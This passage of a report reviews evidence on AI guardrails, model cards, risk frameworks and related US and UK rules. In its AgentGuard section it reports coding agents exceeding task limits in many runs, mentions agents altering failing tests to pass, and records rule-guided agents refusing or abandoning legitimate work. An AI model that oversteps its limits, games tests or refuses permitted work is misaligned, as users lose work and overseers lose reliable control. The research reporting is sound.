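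FlowJudge also gave inconsistent verdicts. Over three runs on the same examples, agreement between its verdicts was only 0.26 to 0.27, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It gave one correct call full marks in one run, but in another it marked the call down for missing information, even though its own explanation said the call met every condition. Mozilla.ai acknowledges that neither guardrail was built for judging tool calls.

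### The same system with and without a guardrail

A detection score doesn't show what a system would have done without protection. Dai and Wang (2026), in *AGENTGUARD*, tested a coding agent with and without protection. They ran Anthropic's Claude Code, using the model Claude Haiku 4.5, on 100 tasks. Each task had several steps and one planted problem, such as an unsafe request or a missing file. The agent did every task three times with AgentGuard and three times without, for 300 runs in each condition.

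AgentGuard has 15 sets of rules drawn from documented failures of coding agents. One rule is not to change a failing test just to make it pass. AgentGuard adds the relevant rules to the agent's instructions before the agent acts. It can't block an action, so it is not a guardrail in the strict sense of a check outside the model.

| Outcome | Without AgentGuard | With AgentGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Agent took an abnormal action, such as exceeding the task's limits | 69.0% | 26.7% |
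| Agent handled the planted problem correctly | 25.0% | 62.7% |
| Agent finished all the legitimate work that was still possible | 49.0% | 42.0% |
| Agent refused or abandoned legitimate work | 0% | 19.3% |
| Agent succeeded on every count | 21.7% | 35.0% |

The rules prevented many bad actions, but they also made the agent refuse or drop work it could safely have done (over-refusal). The rise in over-refusal was too large to be due to chance, though the fall in completed work could be. The rules added only 2.5% to the cost and 3.9% to the time. Three reviewers judged that AgentGuard had made 129 of its 300 runs safer, and that 100 of those 129 lost no legitimate work.

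The benefit would probably be smaller in ordinary use. Every task contained a trap and involved the same software project, and the rules came from failures in the same collection of tasks. The reviewers could also see which runs had used AgentGuard. Over-refusal might be lower in ordinary use because fewer requests would trigger the rules, but the experiment included no trap-free tasks to test this.

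An outside guardrail may add more delay because it runs its own checks. *Quantifying the Safety Tax*, an experiment by one individual, zihaoliu, found that NeMo Guardrails made three model calls for each request, to check the input, write the answer and check the output. But the median response took only 443 milliseconds longer, a 6.8% increase that was not statistically significant.

Experiments run with and without a guardrail can still overstate its effect, because the model behind it may refuse harmful requests by itself. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, counted the two kinds of refusal separately. The share of refusals that came from the guardrail was 0% in one setting, 41–45% in another and 99% in a third, where the test gave the guardrail information it would never have in real use.

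Zhang and colleagues compared two systems protected by guardrails. Both looked safe, refusing 100 and 91 out of 100 harmful requests, but the first system's guardrail produced 99 of its refusals and the second's produced none. In another test, on a model that often complied with harmful requests, one guardrail cut the share of harmful answers from 60% to 2%, while two others left it at 59% and 61%.

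### OneShield's review of contributions to InstructLab

Evidence from live use is scarcer. The volunteers' material in OneShield's self-harm test came from InstructLab, a project in which IBM and Red Hat let anyone submit examples for training language models. About ten people were responsible for checking that submissions followed the code of conduct, which bans insults and sharing private addresses, among other things. OneShield ran as a bot that flagged possible violations and held those submissions until a person reviewed them.

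DeLuca and colleagues report that the bot flagged 8.25% of more than 1,200 submissions and that the reviewers confirmed the violations. Asthana, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Deploying Privacy Guardrails for LLMs*, give a total of 1,256 submissions over three months, so the bot flagged about 104. They describe the flags as privacy risks, while DeLuca and colleagues refer more generally to code of conduct violations. Both teams work at IBM, which developed the tool.

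Unlike a benchmark, their figures show that alerts reached people who could stop a submission. The reviewers' feedback also improved the bot, which had at first treated historical figures and fictional characters as private individuals. But neither team reports checking the submissions that the bot let through, so the number of violations it missed is unknown. Asthana and colleagues' claim that it prevented all potential breaches therefore goes beyond their evidence.

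They also estimate that the bot saved over 300 hours of work, assuming that a manual review takes 15 minutes. This estimate seems to include all 1,256 submissions (314 hours), although people still reviewed the flagged ones. At 15 minutes each, those reviews would have taken 26 hours, which reduces the saving to 288 hours. The saving would be smaller still if staff read the other submissions anyway, for example to judge their quality.

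### Determined attackers

Determined attackers can defeat many published filters. In *OpenAI's new safety tools*, Nolan (2025) asked several experts whether OpenAI should have released gpt-oss-safeguard for anyone to download. David Krueger, an AI safety professor at Mila, said the release would help attackers as well as defenders. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative thought that determined people would get through anyway, but that free filters were still useful against "the less-determined folks". Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute expected openness to cause some trouble in the short term but stronger defences later.

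Using several filters can make misuse harder. If two filters each miss 10% of harmful requests and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% gets past both. The real figure is likely to be higher, because filters trained on similar data tend to miss similar requests. A second filter also adds false alarms, so two filters with 2% false positive rates could block almost 4% of harmless messages. Even an imperfect combination forces many attackers to make more attempts, which gives the operator more chances to notice them and close their accounts.

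## Are model cards filled in, and does anyone act on them?

Model cards are meant to help people decide whether to use a model, before the stage when guardrails work, which is while the model is running. Researchers have counted millions of cards and analysed the text of many thousands, but they have hardly studied whether the cards change readers' decisions.

### The 2019 proposal

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, a team based mostly at Google, proposed that developers publish a record of one or two pages with each trained model. They presented the proposal at a conference in January 2019. They worried that buyers couldn't find out about a model's systematic errors before using it. Joy Buolamwini, for example, found as a graduate student at MIT that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. Her later research with others showed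 that such systems made disproportionately many mistakes with darker-skinned women.

A full card has nine sections:

- Model details cover who made the model, when, which version it is and what licence applies.
- Intended use covers the purposes and users the developer had in mind, and uses the model is not suitable for.
- Factors are the groups of people, equipment and conditions that might affect performance.
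- Metrics are the measures of performance and any thresholds the developer chose.
- Evaluation data describes the data used for testing.
- Training data describes the data the model learned from, as far as the developer can disclose it.
- Quantitative analyses give the test results, broken down by group.
- Ethical considerations cover matters such as sensitive data and possible harms.
- Caveats and recommendations cover anything else a user should know.

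The breakdown by group is the most distinctive part of a model card. Suppose, with invented figures, that a tenth of the faces in a test set belong to darker-skinned women. A face detector that finds only 70% of their faces and about 98% of everyone else's would still find 95% overall.

Separate results for women and for darker-skinned people can also hide a problem for darker-skinned women. Mitchell and colleagues cite a failed 1976 lawsuit in which Black women accused General Motors of discriminatory hiring. The judges reasoned that the company employed many women and many Black people. But the women were white secretaries and the Black employees were men in factory jobs. The proposal therefore also asks for results on combinations of groups.

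The two sample cards described a smile detector and a toxic-comment detector, so the template focuses on fairness. It has no section on hacking, weapons or how easily a user can talk a model out of refusing. Later researchers had to decide what counted as safety information in a card.

### How many models have a card

Hugging Face displays a model's card, which is a text file, on the model's page. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined all 74,970 models on the site in October 2022 and found cards for 32,111 of them, or 42.8%. (Their text gives 44.2%, which doesn't match the counts.) The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

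By 2025, the site was far larger and cards were more common. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) found that 67% of 1.86 million models had a card. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found cards for 498 of the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026.

These figures are compatible because the first two cover every model on the site and the third covers only the most popular. A developer who picks one of the most popular models will almost certainly find a card, but about a third of all models on the site have none.

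The 67% also includes some nearly empty cards. The shortest card in Laufer and colleagues' data had 11 characters, while the median had about 238 words. Some of the growth since 2022 may come from software that writes cards automatically. Liang and colleagues found that only 639 cards had a section on environmental impact, and that model-building tools seemed to have generated 542 of those sections.

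Many models on Hugging Face are adaptations of other models. A developer might train an existing model further on new data (fine-tuning) or compress it to run on a cheaper computer. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants on the site, some of them several generations removed from the original. Laufer and colleagues found that model cards tend to become shorter and more standardised as developers adapt models. This is worrying because fine-tuning can change which requests a model refuses, so the original developer's safety tests may no longer apply.

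### How many cards cover safety

Estimates of the share of model cards that contain safety information range from about 10% to 75%. The highest estimate comes from Chae and colleagues, who searched the cards of the 500 most downloaded models for terms drawn from NIST's risk categories. They report safety-specific fields for 376 models, or 75.2%. Terms about information security appeared for 288 models, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers for 256, and harmful bias for 183.

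The lowest figure comes from *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026). An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable inventory of what went into a model, including its data, licence and known limits. The researchers took the 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads and ran a free program that fills in a fixed set of fields from each model's page. The safety risk field had an entry for 9,555 models, or 9.76%.

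*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined a much smaller sample of 100 Hugging Face cards and recorded whether each card covered a topic in detail, only mentioned it or left it out.

| Study | Sample | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 32,111 cards, October 2022 | A section on limitations | 17.4% |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 100 cards, 2025 | Any coverage of safety evaluation | about 65% |
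| Chae and colleagues | 500 most downloaded models, January 2026 | Safety-specific fields | 75.2% |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 models with over 100 downloads, 2026 | An entry for safety risks | 9.76% |

Part of the gap between 75% and 10% comes from differences between the samples. A model with a few hundred downloads may be one person's experiment, while most of the top 500 come from companies or established research groups.

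The method probably matters at least as much. The program that Erfan and colleagues used found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models. That can't be right, because Liang and colleagues had found many cards with a section on uses, and most of those sections described what the model was for. Mamirov and colleagues found usage information under 97 different section names in their 100 cards, which helps explain the zero, because a program that looks for a particular label will miss much of that information.

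The program can also overcount. It recorded a description for 99.99% of the models, but only 211 of those descriptions contained more than placeholder text. Still, it did detect some real differences between models. Among text-generation models that linked to a research paper and named their training data, 26% had a safety risk entry, compared with 5% of those that did neither. The 10% figure is therefore better evidence that software has trouble finding safety information than that 90% of the models have none.

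A keyword search has the opposite weakness, because it can count a card that has only one sentence about safety. Chae and colleagues say that safety sections often contain only a broad disclaimer, such as a warning that the model may generate harmful content. A developer can't do much with that. A useful card would describe which attacks the model's maker tried, how often they worked and under what conditions. Mamirov and colleagues also found that cards often covered safety evaluation only superficially, so the share of popular models with useful safety information is probably well below 75%.

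### What developers leave out

Developers fill in the technical sections much more often than the ones about risk. In Liang and colleagues' data, 74.3% of cards had a section on training, compared with 15.4% for evaluation and 17.4% for limitations. Even among the 100 most downloaded models with cards, 39% had a limitations section. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, 2025) compared 26 sets of ethical guidelines with actual cards and earlier studies of them, and found that developers emphasised capability and reliability and neglected fairness, explainability and user autonomy. It examined only ten cards directly, but its findings fit Liang and colleagues' larger counts.

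The difference in effort probably explains some of this. A developer already has the training settings in a file and can paste them into the card. Describing limitations means testing for them, then publishing the results beside a model the developer wants people to use. Hugging Face's user research, which Liang and colleagues cite, found that limitations and uses were the hardest sections to write.

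A detailed card can also be wrong. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 500 models that classify the sentiment of a text, such as whether a review is positive or negative, with nearly 80,000 human annotations. About 88% of the developers had overstated their model's performance in the card, and about 80% of the models came without detailed information on the model itself, its training and its evaluation.

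Sentiment models are a narrow and fairly old category, so the 88% may not apply to the latest chatbots. The figure also doesn't prove dishonesty, since a model usually scores better on test data that resembles its training data than on other data. But someone who relied on these cards would usually have expected too much of the models. Liang and colleagues point out that cards don't go through peer review as scientific papers do.

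### Do popular models have better cards?

Two studies seem to disagree about whether more popular models have better model cards. Chae and colleagues found that, among the 500 most downloaded models, downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many safety and governance terms a card contained. But *What do we know about Hugging Face?* (Jones, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) found that the 1,000 most popular models had significantly better documentation than the 1,000 least popular in its sample.

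Jones and colleagues compared the two ends of a list of the 15,000 most popular models on the site. Chae and colleagues looked only at the very top, where nearly every model has a card and all of them have many users. Documentation could improve a great deal between the 15,000th model and the 500th and then stop improving.

The studies also measured different things. Jones and colleagues had GPT-4 check each card for five sections: a description, limitations, instructions for use, training and evaluation. They combined this score with a count of more than 20 pieces of metadata, such as the licence. A card with excellent installation instructions and no safety information could do well on this measure but would do badly in Chae and colleagues' count.

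Among the most downloaded models, the amount of safety text in a card depends more on the developer than on the number of downloads. Cards from Meta and Google tend to contain many safety terms, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models contain few. Qwen models made up 19.2% of the 500, so many very popular models had little safety text.

A third study supports a weak link between popularity and documentation. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, compared the most downloaded tenth of 66,909 models with the least downloaded 80%. The median card had 451 words in the popular group and 234 in the other. The researchers measured the overlap between the groups with a statistic called Cliff's delta, which is

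δ = P(popular card is longer) − P(unpopular card is longer).

The association between a model's popularity and the length of its card was 0.296. If there are few ties, a randomly chosen popular model has a longer card than a randomly chosen less popular one about (1 + 0.296) / 2, or 65%, of the time. That is better than chance, but too weak for a buyer to rely on popularity instead of reading the card. Popular models' cards also had more code examples and more links to software and papers. None of the 31 features that Wu and colleagues recorded measured safety information.

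None of these comparisons shows that good documentation makes a model popular. Jones and colleagues suggest that a model may instead become popular because it performs well, and then acquire documentation because many people use it.

### Cards from the leading companies

The largest AI companies publish much longer documents, often called system cards, about their main models. Mamirov and colleagues scored public documentation for 50 models from large and small developers. Safety evaluations and critical risks, such as weapons and hacking, made up 45% of the total score. Three language models judged by majority vote how fully the documents covered each topic. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored around 80%, while most developers scored below 60%.

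The lowest-scoring topics included deception, hallucination (stating false things as fact) and child safety. Each was worth up to four points per model. Across the 50 models, developers lost 74% of the available points on deception, 62% on hallucination and 58% on child safety. Some of the 50 were vision models, though, for which a test of deception may make little sense.

Anthropic's high score contrasts with its low one in Reuel and colleagues' study, which mostly covered effects on society and the environment rather than dangerous capabilities. A company can write hundreds of pages about hacking and biological weapons while barely mentioning how much electricity the model used.

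Even thorough documents are hard to compare. OpenAI's documents for GPT-5 cover red teaming by several outside organisations in detail, Anthropic's for Claude 4.5 include more on how the model behaves as an agent, and Meta's for Llama 4 emphasise safeguards and environmental impact. A bank choosing among the three models might not find the same test reported for all of them. Mamirov and colleagues also found that developers often fail to update their documents when a model changes.

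Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but published its model card about three weeks later. A late card can still help people who adopt the model afterwards, but the earliest users have to decide whether to use the model before they can read the card. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

### The experiment with 42 cards

Liang and colleagues also tested what happens when a model gets a better card. They chose 42 fairly popular models that had no card or a card of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote a detailed card for each model. The new cards averaged almost 600 words, and each took about 40 minutes to write.

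The team uploaded 26 cards in one week of November 2022 and the other 16 a week later. It compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, and did the same for 92 similar models whose cards it left alone. The estimated effect of a card is

(change in models with new cards) − (change in comparison models).

This removes anything that affects both groups equally, such as a general rise in traffic to the site.

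In the second batch, downloads of models with new cards rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while downloads of the comparison models did not change significantly. In the first batch, downloads rose by 2.2% for models with new cards and 2.4% for the comparison models, so the estimated effect was slightly negative.

Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This isn't convincing, because the holiday, on 24 November, fell within three weeks of both uploads, and the comparison models should also have lost downloads to it. The second batch had only 16 models, so a jump in downloads for a few of them could account for much of the 29% increase. The experiment is best read as weak evidence that a good card sometimes attracts users.

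A rise in downloads after a model gets a new card is not evidence that people used the model more safely. For example, a model might have 1,000 downloads a week, 50 of them by developers who want it for medical advice, which it gives badly. Suppose a new card warns against medical use and also explains how to install the model. Forty of those developers choose something else, and the clear instructions attract 100 other people. Downloads rise by 6%, entirely because of the instructions. Without those 100 people, downloads would have fallen by 4% and the card would have looked like a failure, even though it had stopped 40 developers from choosing a model that gives bad medical advice.

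### What readers do with a card

A better experiment would give developers a realistic task and several models to choose from. Half would see a card that disclosed a serious problem with one model, and the other half would see the same card without the disclosure. The researchers could then compare how many in each group chose that model, and whether those who chose it despite the disclosure added a safeguard.

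Later research has only partly addressed this question. *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (2025) includes a small pilot study of a redesigned card that puts the most relevant information first. Participants compared it with the original documentation for a general, a medical and a creative language model. In all three cases, they said the new version helped them understand the task more quickly and was the one they would consult. When asked how much detail they wanted, 15 of 23 chose one of the two most detailed options.

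People may prefer a clear card but pick the same model they would have picked anyway. The researchers caution that the pilot is not definitive evidence of better work in practice.

Readers who ignore a warning in a card often face no consequences. Chae and colleagues found an acceptable use policy, which bans particular uses of a model, for only 21.2% of the 500 most downloaded models. A permissive open-source licence, which generally lets people use the model for anything, covered 61.4%. Alibaba has written a usage policy for Qwen, but the models' cards and licences don't refer to it, so many users probably never see it. Even a binding policy is hard to enforce once people have downloaded a model, because the developer can't see what they do with it.

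### Mandatory disclosure in US health software

Health software in the United States is a case where a government required something like a model card. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a certification programme for electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary in principle, but hospitals rely on it to take part in some Medicare programmes.

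Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes the requirement, which came from a rule known as HTI-1. From January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool, such as one that warns of sepsis or a likely return to hospital, had to show its users 31 "source attributes". These included who built and funded the tool, which patients it was for, its known risks, its training data, how well it performed and how the developer would maintain it.

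This covers much of what Mitchell and colleagues had asked for, and readers had an obvious reason to care. A children's hospital, for instance, could check whether a developer had tested its sepsis alert on children. If the developer had tested it only on adults, the hospital could reject the tool, run its own trial or tell doctors to treat the alerts with caution.

In December 2025, less than a year after the requirement took effect, ONC proposed another rule, HTI-5, that would remove it, arguing that the disclosures had no demonstrated clinical utility. That fairly describes the evidence on model cards in general, since no study discussed here shows that a card led to a safer decision. But the benefit may be undemonstrated because hospitals ignored the disclosures or because nobody measured what hospitals did with them.

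Clinical utility may also be too narrow a test. A doctor seeing a patient is unlikely to read 31 items about the software. The people who choose, configure and review a hospital's tools have more time and more power to act. A good study would examine whether the disclosures changed which tools hospitals bought or switched off and how they set alert thresholds.

ONC finalised its HTI-5 rule on 26 October 2026. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) reports that the agency significantly scaled back its original plans. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that it delayed decisions on information blocking, the practice of obstructing the exchange of health data. The final rule still removes the AI disclosures, a change that *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic,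 2026) describes as the elimination of AI model cards. The $1.55 billion is the estimated saving from the whole rule, which also drops 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revises seven, so it does not measure what the disclosures cost.

The old requirement has not quite ended. According to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), most of the new rule takes effect on 27 December 2026, 60 days after its publication on 28 October, and a few amendments follow on 1 January 2027. After that, hospitals can still ask for the same information in their contracts. A large hospital group may be able to insist on it, but a small rural hospital has much less bargaining power.

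The change will also make the effect of the disclosures harder to study. Developers who keep publishing them voluntarily will probably be the ones with the best results, so comparing tools with and without disclosures would make the disclosures look more useful than they are.

### The UK's records of government algorithms

The UK government uses a similar template, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, for its own systems. A public body describes what an algorithmic tool does, why it uses the tool, how staff oversee it and what the risks are. The government then publishes the record. In 2024, it made the standard mandatory for central government departments.

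Publication was slow at first. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 published records in January 2025. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how many tools the standard covers.

Unlike most cards on Hugging Face, these records describe a particular use. A government record can show whether a civil servant checks a language model's output before stopping a benefit payment, which a general card for the model can't. The claimant, a journalist or an MP could use that information to challenge the decision. A count of records doesn't show how often this happens. Nor does it show whether departments fill in the template before they choose a tool, when the risks they write down could still change their minds, or only after they have started using it.

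## Do risk frameworks change what organisations do?

An organisation can fill in a model card or a transparency record after choosing a tool. A risk framework is meant to make managers think about harm before they decide to build or launch a system, and to keep them checking once it is running.

The best-known risk framework is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023). It is voluntary and covers any kind of AI in any industry. It divides risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and lists 72 outcomes under them, such as having a way to inventory AI systems. In July 2024, NIST added a profile that proposes actions for risks particular to generative AI.

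### The four functions in one case

Suppose a supermarket chain wants a chatbot to interview applicants for shop jobs. The chatbot would ask about experience and availability, score the answers and pass the best applicants to a store manager. The chain decides to follow NIST's framework.

| Function | What NIST asks for | What the chain might do | What NIST leaves to the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
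| Govern | Policies, clear responsibilities and training | Put the head of recruitment in charge and teach store managers what the scores mean | How much time, money and authority she gets |
| Map | A record of the system's purpose, users, benefits and possible harms | Note that people who write English as a second language may score badly for reasons unrelated to the job | How much risk to accept |
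| Measure | Tests in conditions similar to real use, with documented results | Compare scores between groups of applicants in a trial | What result counts as a failure |
| Manage | A decision on whether to proceed, plans for the main risks and a way to switch the system off | Launch the chatbot, with a person checking low scores | Whether to launch at all |

In the trial, the chatbot passes 60% of applicants whose first language is English and 42% of the others, a gap of 18 percentage points. NIST points out that a system that replaces human work needs a human baseline, so the chain checks its store managers' past decisions. The managers passed 58% of native English speakers and 50% of the others, a gap of 8 points.

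NIST wants the chain to test for bias and document the result, but its framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". If one chain accepts gaps of up to 20 points and a rival accepts only 5, just the first can launch this chatbot, even though both may have followed every step.

NIST has a reasonable case for not setting a limit on acceptable risk, because the same framework has to cover both hiring chatbots and power grids, and no single limit would suit both. It also tells organisations to follow any existing laws and industry rules on acceptable risk before setting their own limits. But a job applicant who hears that a company follows the NIST framework learns very little about how its chatbot will treat her.

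The statement may not even mean that the chain completed all four functions, because NIST says that its suggested actions are not a checklist and that organisations may choose among the categories. NIST also gives organisations the option of writing one profile of how they manage risk now and another of how they want to manage it, then planning how to close the gaps. It mentions hiring as a possible subject for a profile. A customer would learn much more from two such profiles of the chain than from a logo on its website.

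NIST is also revising the framework, according to a notice on the online version of *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). The White House told NIST in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. This could affect the outcomes on building diverse teams, though the notice doesn't mention the outcome on testing for bias.

### What the surveys measured

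The interviews that Deng and colleagues reviewed can't show what share of organisations use the NIST framework. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* web page links to examples of organisations using it, but organisations with few results to report are unlikely to appear there.

A much larger survey covers AI governance in general. ISACA, a professional association for people in fields such as IT audit and security, describes its 2026 poll in *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy*. The published results don't include the number of organisations that use NIST's framework, but several concern things NIST recommends. BriefGlance's summary of the poll, *AI Adoption Surges, But ROI and Governance Lag in 2026 ISACA Survey*, adds figures on written policies.

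| Finding | Source | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| 33% of organisations train all employees in AI, up from 22% in 2025 | ISACA | Awareness of AI, though not necessarily of any framework |
| Many practitioners report using the NIST framework | Deng and colleagues | A claim to follow it |
| 38% of organisations have a formal AI policy, up from 28% in 2025 | BriefGlance | A document |
| 12% have a documented way to shut down or override AI systems and test it regularly | ISACA | A document and a regular practice |

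None of these figures measures whether organisations changed a decision, such as by postponing a launch. The shutdown figure comes closest, because staff have to act to test a procedure. The other 88% should not all count as unprepared, because some of their organisations may have a procedure that nobody tests, and some respondents may not know.

Even so, the poll suggests that organisations have done much more to write policies than to put them into practice. If both figures cover all respondents, at most 32% of organisations with a formal policy (12 of every 38) also have a regularly tested shutdown procedure. ISACA also found that 56% of respondents didn't know how long it would take to halt an AI system during a security incident. It found that 43% were highly confident that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to leaders or regulators, while 27% had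 little or no confidence. But teams that have never had a serious incident may be overconfident.

A government auditor could get more direct evidence of an organisation's decisions than a poll provides. In the supermarket's case, the auditor could ask for the trial results and the minutes of the meeting that approved the launch, then check whether anyone changed the chatbot between the trial and the meeting.

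### Customers and insurers

Organisations may adopt a framework because of pressure from customers. NIST asks users of its framework to manage the risks of software they buy, so they have reason to question suppliers. A supermarket buying a chatbot, for example, can ask the seller for test results broken down by group. A seller that organises its answers around NIST's outcomes can reuse them for the next customer. This could spread the framework to companies that would not otherwise have chosen it, but a seller can satisfy a questionnaire with documents alone, without changing its practices.

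An insurer might ask similar questions before agreeing to cover a company's AI. It has a stronger reason than most customers to check the answers, because it pays when something goes wrong. But it might not check carefully, since examining a chatbot costs far more than reading a form.

### Legal protection in Texas

State law can offer a more direct reward. The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, which the Texas Legislature passed in 2025, bans certain uses of AI, including deliberate discrimination and attempts to encourage suicide. It took effect on 1 January 2026.

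A company sued under the act is not liable if it discovered the violation in certain ways, such as through red teaming or feedback from someone who believes a violation has occurred. An internal review also counts, but only if the company "substantially complies" with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework.

Following NIST's framework is therefore not enough, because the review also has to find the violation. The law firm Baker Botts lists compliance with the framework as a protection in its own right, which is broader than the wording of the act. A company that relied on that reading and never looked for violations might not be protected in court.

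The incentive is limited because a company can get the same protection through red teaming without adopting any framework. Only the state's attorney general can bring these cases, and the office must also give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. Penalties start at $10,000 for a violation that the company could have fixed and reach $200,000 for one that it couldn't, with up to $40,000 a day for a continuing violation.

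The protection might be almost useless to the supermarket. The act bans only intentional discrimination and specifies that unequal results alone don't prove intent. An accidental 18-point gap is the kind of problem an internal review might find, but it probably wouldn't violate the act anyway. The protection also doesn't cover lawsuits under other discrimination laws.

Because Texas refers to the latest version of the profile, it has also allowed a federal agency to change the standard without a vote in the state legislature. If NIST weakens or strengthens the profile, companies in Texas will have to meet the new version to use that protection.

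### Colorado's change of direction

Colorado's 2024 AI Act was more demanding. It would have required companies that used AI in important decisions, including hiring, to run a risk-management programme and assess the effects of their systems every year. It also offered legal defences, one of which depended on following NIST's framework or a similar one.

The main requirements of Colorado's original AI law were due to start on 30 June 2026, but a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). On 14 May, the governor signed a replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026). The new law does not name any risk framework, and complying with it is not a defence to breaking other laws.

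Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* lists what Colorado dropped, including the risk-management programme, the annual assessments, the duty to use reasonable care and the legal defences. The law firm considers the old standards vague. EPIC (2026), a privacy campaign group, objects that the state removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

The new duties are narrower but more definite. If the supermarket rejects a Colorado applicant partly because of the chatbot's score, it has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the chatbot played. The applicant can correct wrong personal data and, where "commercially reasonable", ask for a review by a trained person who can overturn the decision. The chatbot's developer must also give the supermarket much of what a good model card contains, such as known limitations and inappropriate uses.

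A rejected applicant might gain more from a human review than from a risk programme she never hears about. But the review comes only after the rejection, and only if she asks for it, whereas a risk programme might have exposed the gap before the chatbot interviewed anyone.

The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it. From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year on enforcement actions and on how many companies received time to fix a violation. These reports will show some of the law's effects, but they won't include companies that improved their chatbots to avoid enforcement.

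The repeal also lets researchers study why companies run risk programmes. Some companies presumably built theirs to prepare for the 2024 act. Those that now dismantle them probably had them mainly because of the legal requirement, while those that keep them may have found them useful or may have customers who still demand them.

### What OpenAI's own framework commits it to

When a company writes its own framework, outsiders have to work out how much it has promised. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) tried to do this systematically for the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework. That framework describes how the company tests models for dangerous abilities and decides what safeguards they need.

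Their method comes from research on how objects shape behaviour. A speed bump, for instance, asks drivers to slow down, but a driver can ignore it and accept the jolt. A locked gate leaves no choice. The researchers applied the same idea to the clauses of the document, using a scale with these terms:

- **Demand** means that the person has to do something.
- **Request** means that the document asks for an action but the person can avoid it.
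- **Encourage** and **discourage** mean that it makes an action more or less likely.
- **Allow** means that it leaves the choice open.
- **Refuse** means that it rules the action out.

The answer can depend on the person or group, so the researchers coded the clauses separately for OpenAI's chief executive, its internal Safety Advisory Group and its board's safety committee. They also compared the dangers OpenAI had chosen to test for with 24 categories of AI risk from earlier research.

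The researchers found no clause in OpenAI's framework that requires testing. The framework requests systematic testing for only some of the risks in three of the 24 categories, requests research without systematic testing in another three, and merely allows testing in the remaining 18. The main subjects are biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself.

OpenAI's chief executive can reject the advisory group's recommendations or decide without consulting it. The board can reverse the chief executive's decisions, but the framework doesn't specify when it must. OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model. In that case, it promises to announce the change, remain more protective than the competitor, and check that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

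Coggins and colleagues are convincing about who has the final say, but some of their other judgments are too harsh. One reason they give for saying the document demands nothing is that it is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". By that standard, no voluntary policy could demand anything, so the scale couldn't distinguish a strict policy from a loose one.

The researchers also say that the framework encourages OpenAI to release models with a "medium" ability to cause severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. As evidence, they cite OpenAI's decision to drop the "low" and "medium" ratings because these had played no part in its safety work. "Allows" would be fairer than "encourages", since removing a label gives nobody a new reason to release a model. The researchers also believed that Sam Altman, the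 chief executive, helped to lead the board's safety committee, which he had left in September 2024.

The framework's wording also can't show what OpenAI does, which may be more or less than it promises. For example, the company tested its o3 and o4-mini models for bias, hallucination and deception, among other things, although the framework didn't require this.

### The same scale applied to NIST

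NIST's framework gives organisations similar choices. Under one outcome, NIST asks them to plan and document a response to every high-priority risk, which can be to mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept it. On the researchers' scale, NIST *requests* a written response and *allows* the organisation to accept the risk. The supermarket could therefore rate the chatbot's 18-point gap as a high priority, document its decision to accept the gap and launch the chatbot unchanged.

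Another outcome concerns switching off a system that behaves in ways inconsistent with its intended use. NIST asks for a working mechanism and clearly assigned responsibility, but lets the organisation judge when the chatbot's behaviour is bad enough to shut it down. This outcome is harder to satisfy with paperwork, because someone has to be able to turn the chatbot off.

The method also covers whether people know about an option, are able to use it and have the organisation's support. In the supermarket, the head of recruitment might know where the switch is and have permission to use it, but still hesitate in December if her manager expects 2,000 new staff by Christmas. A written procedure won't help much if everyone knows that following it would damage her career.

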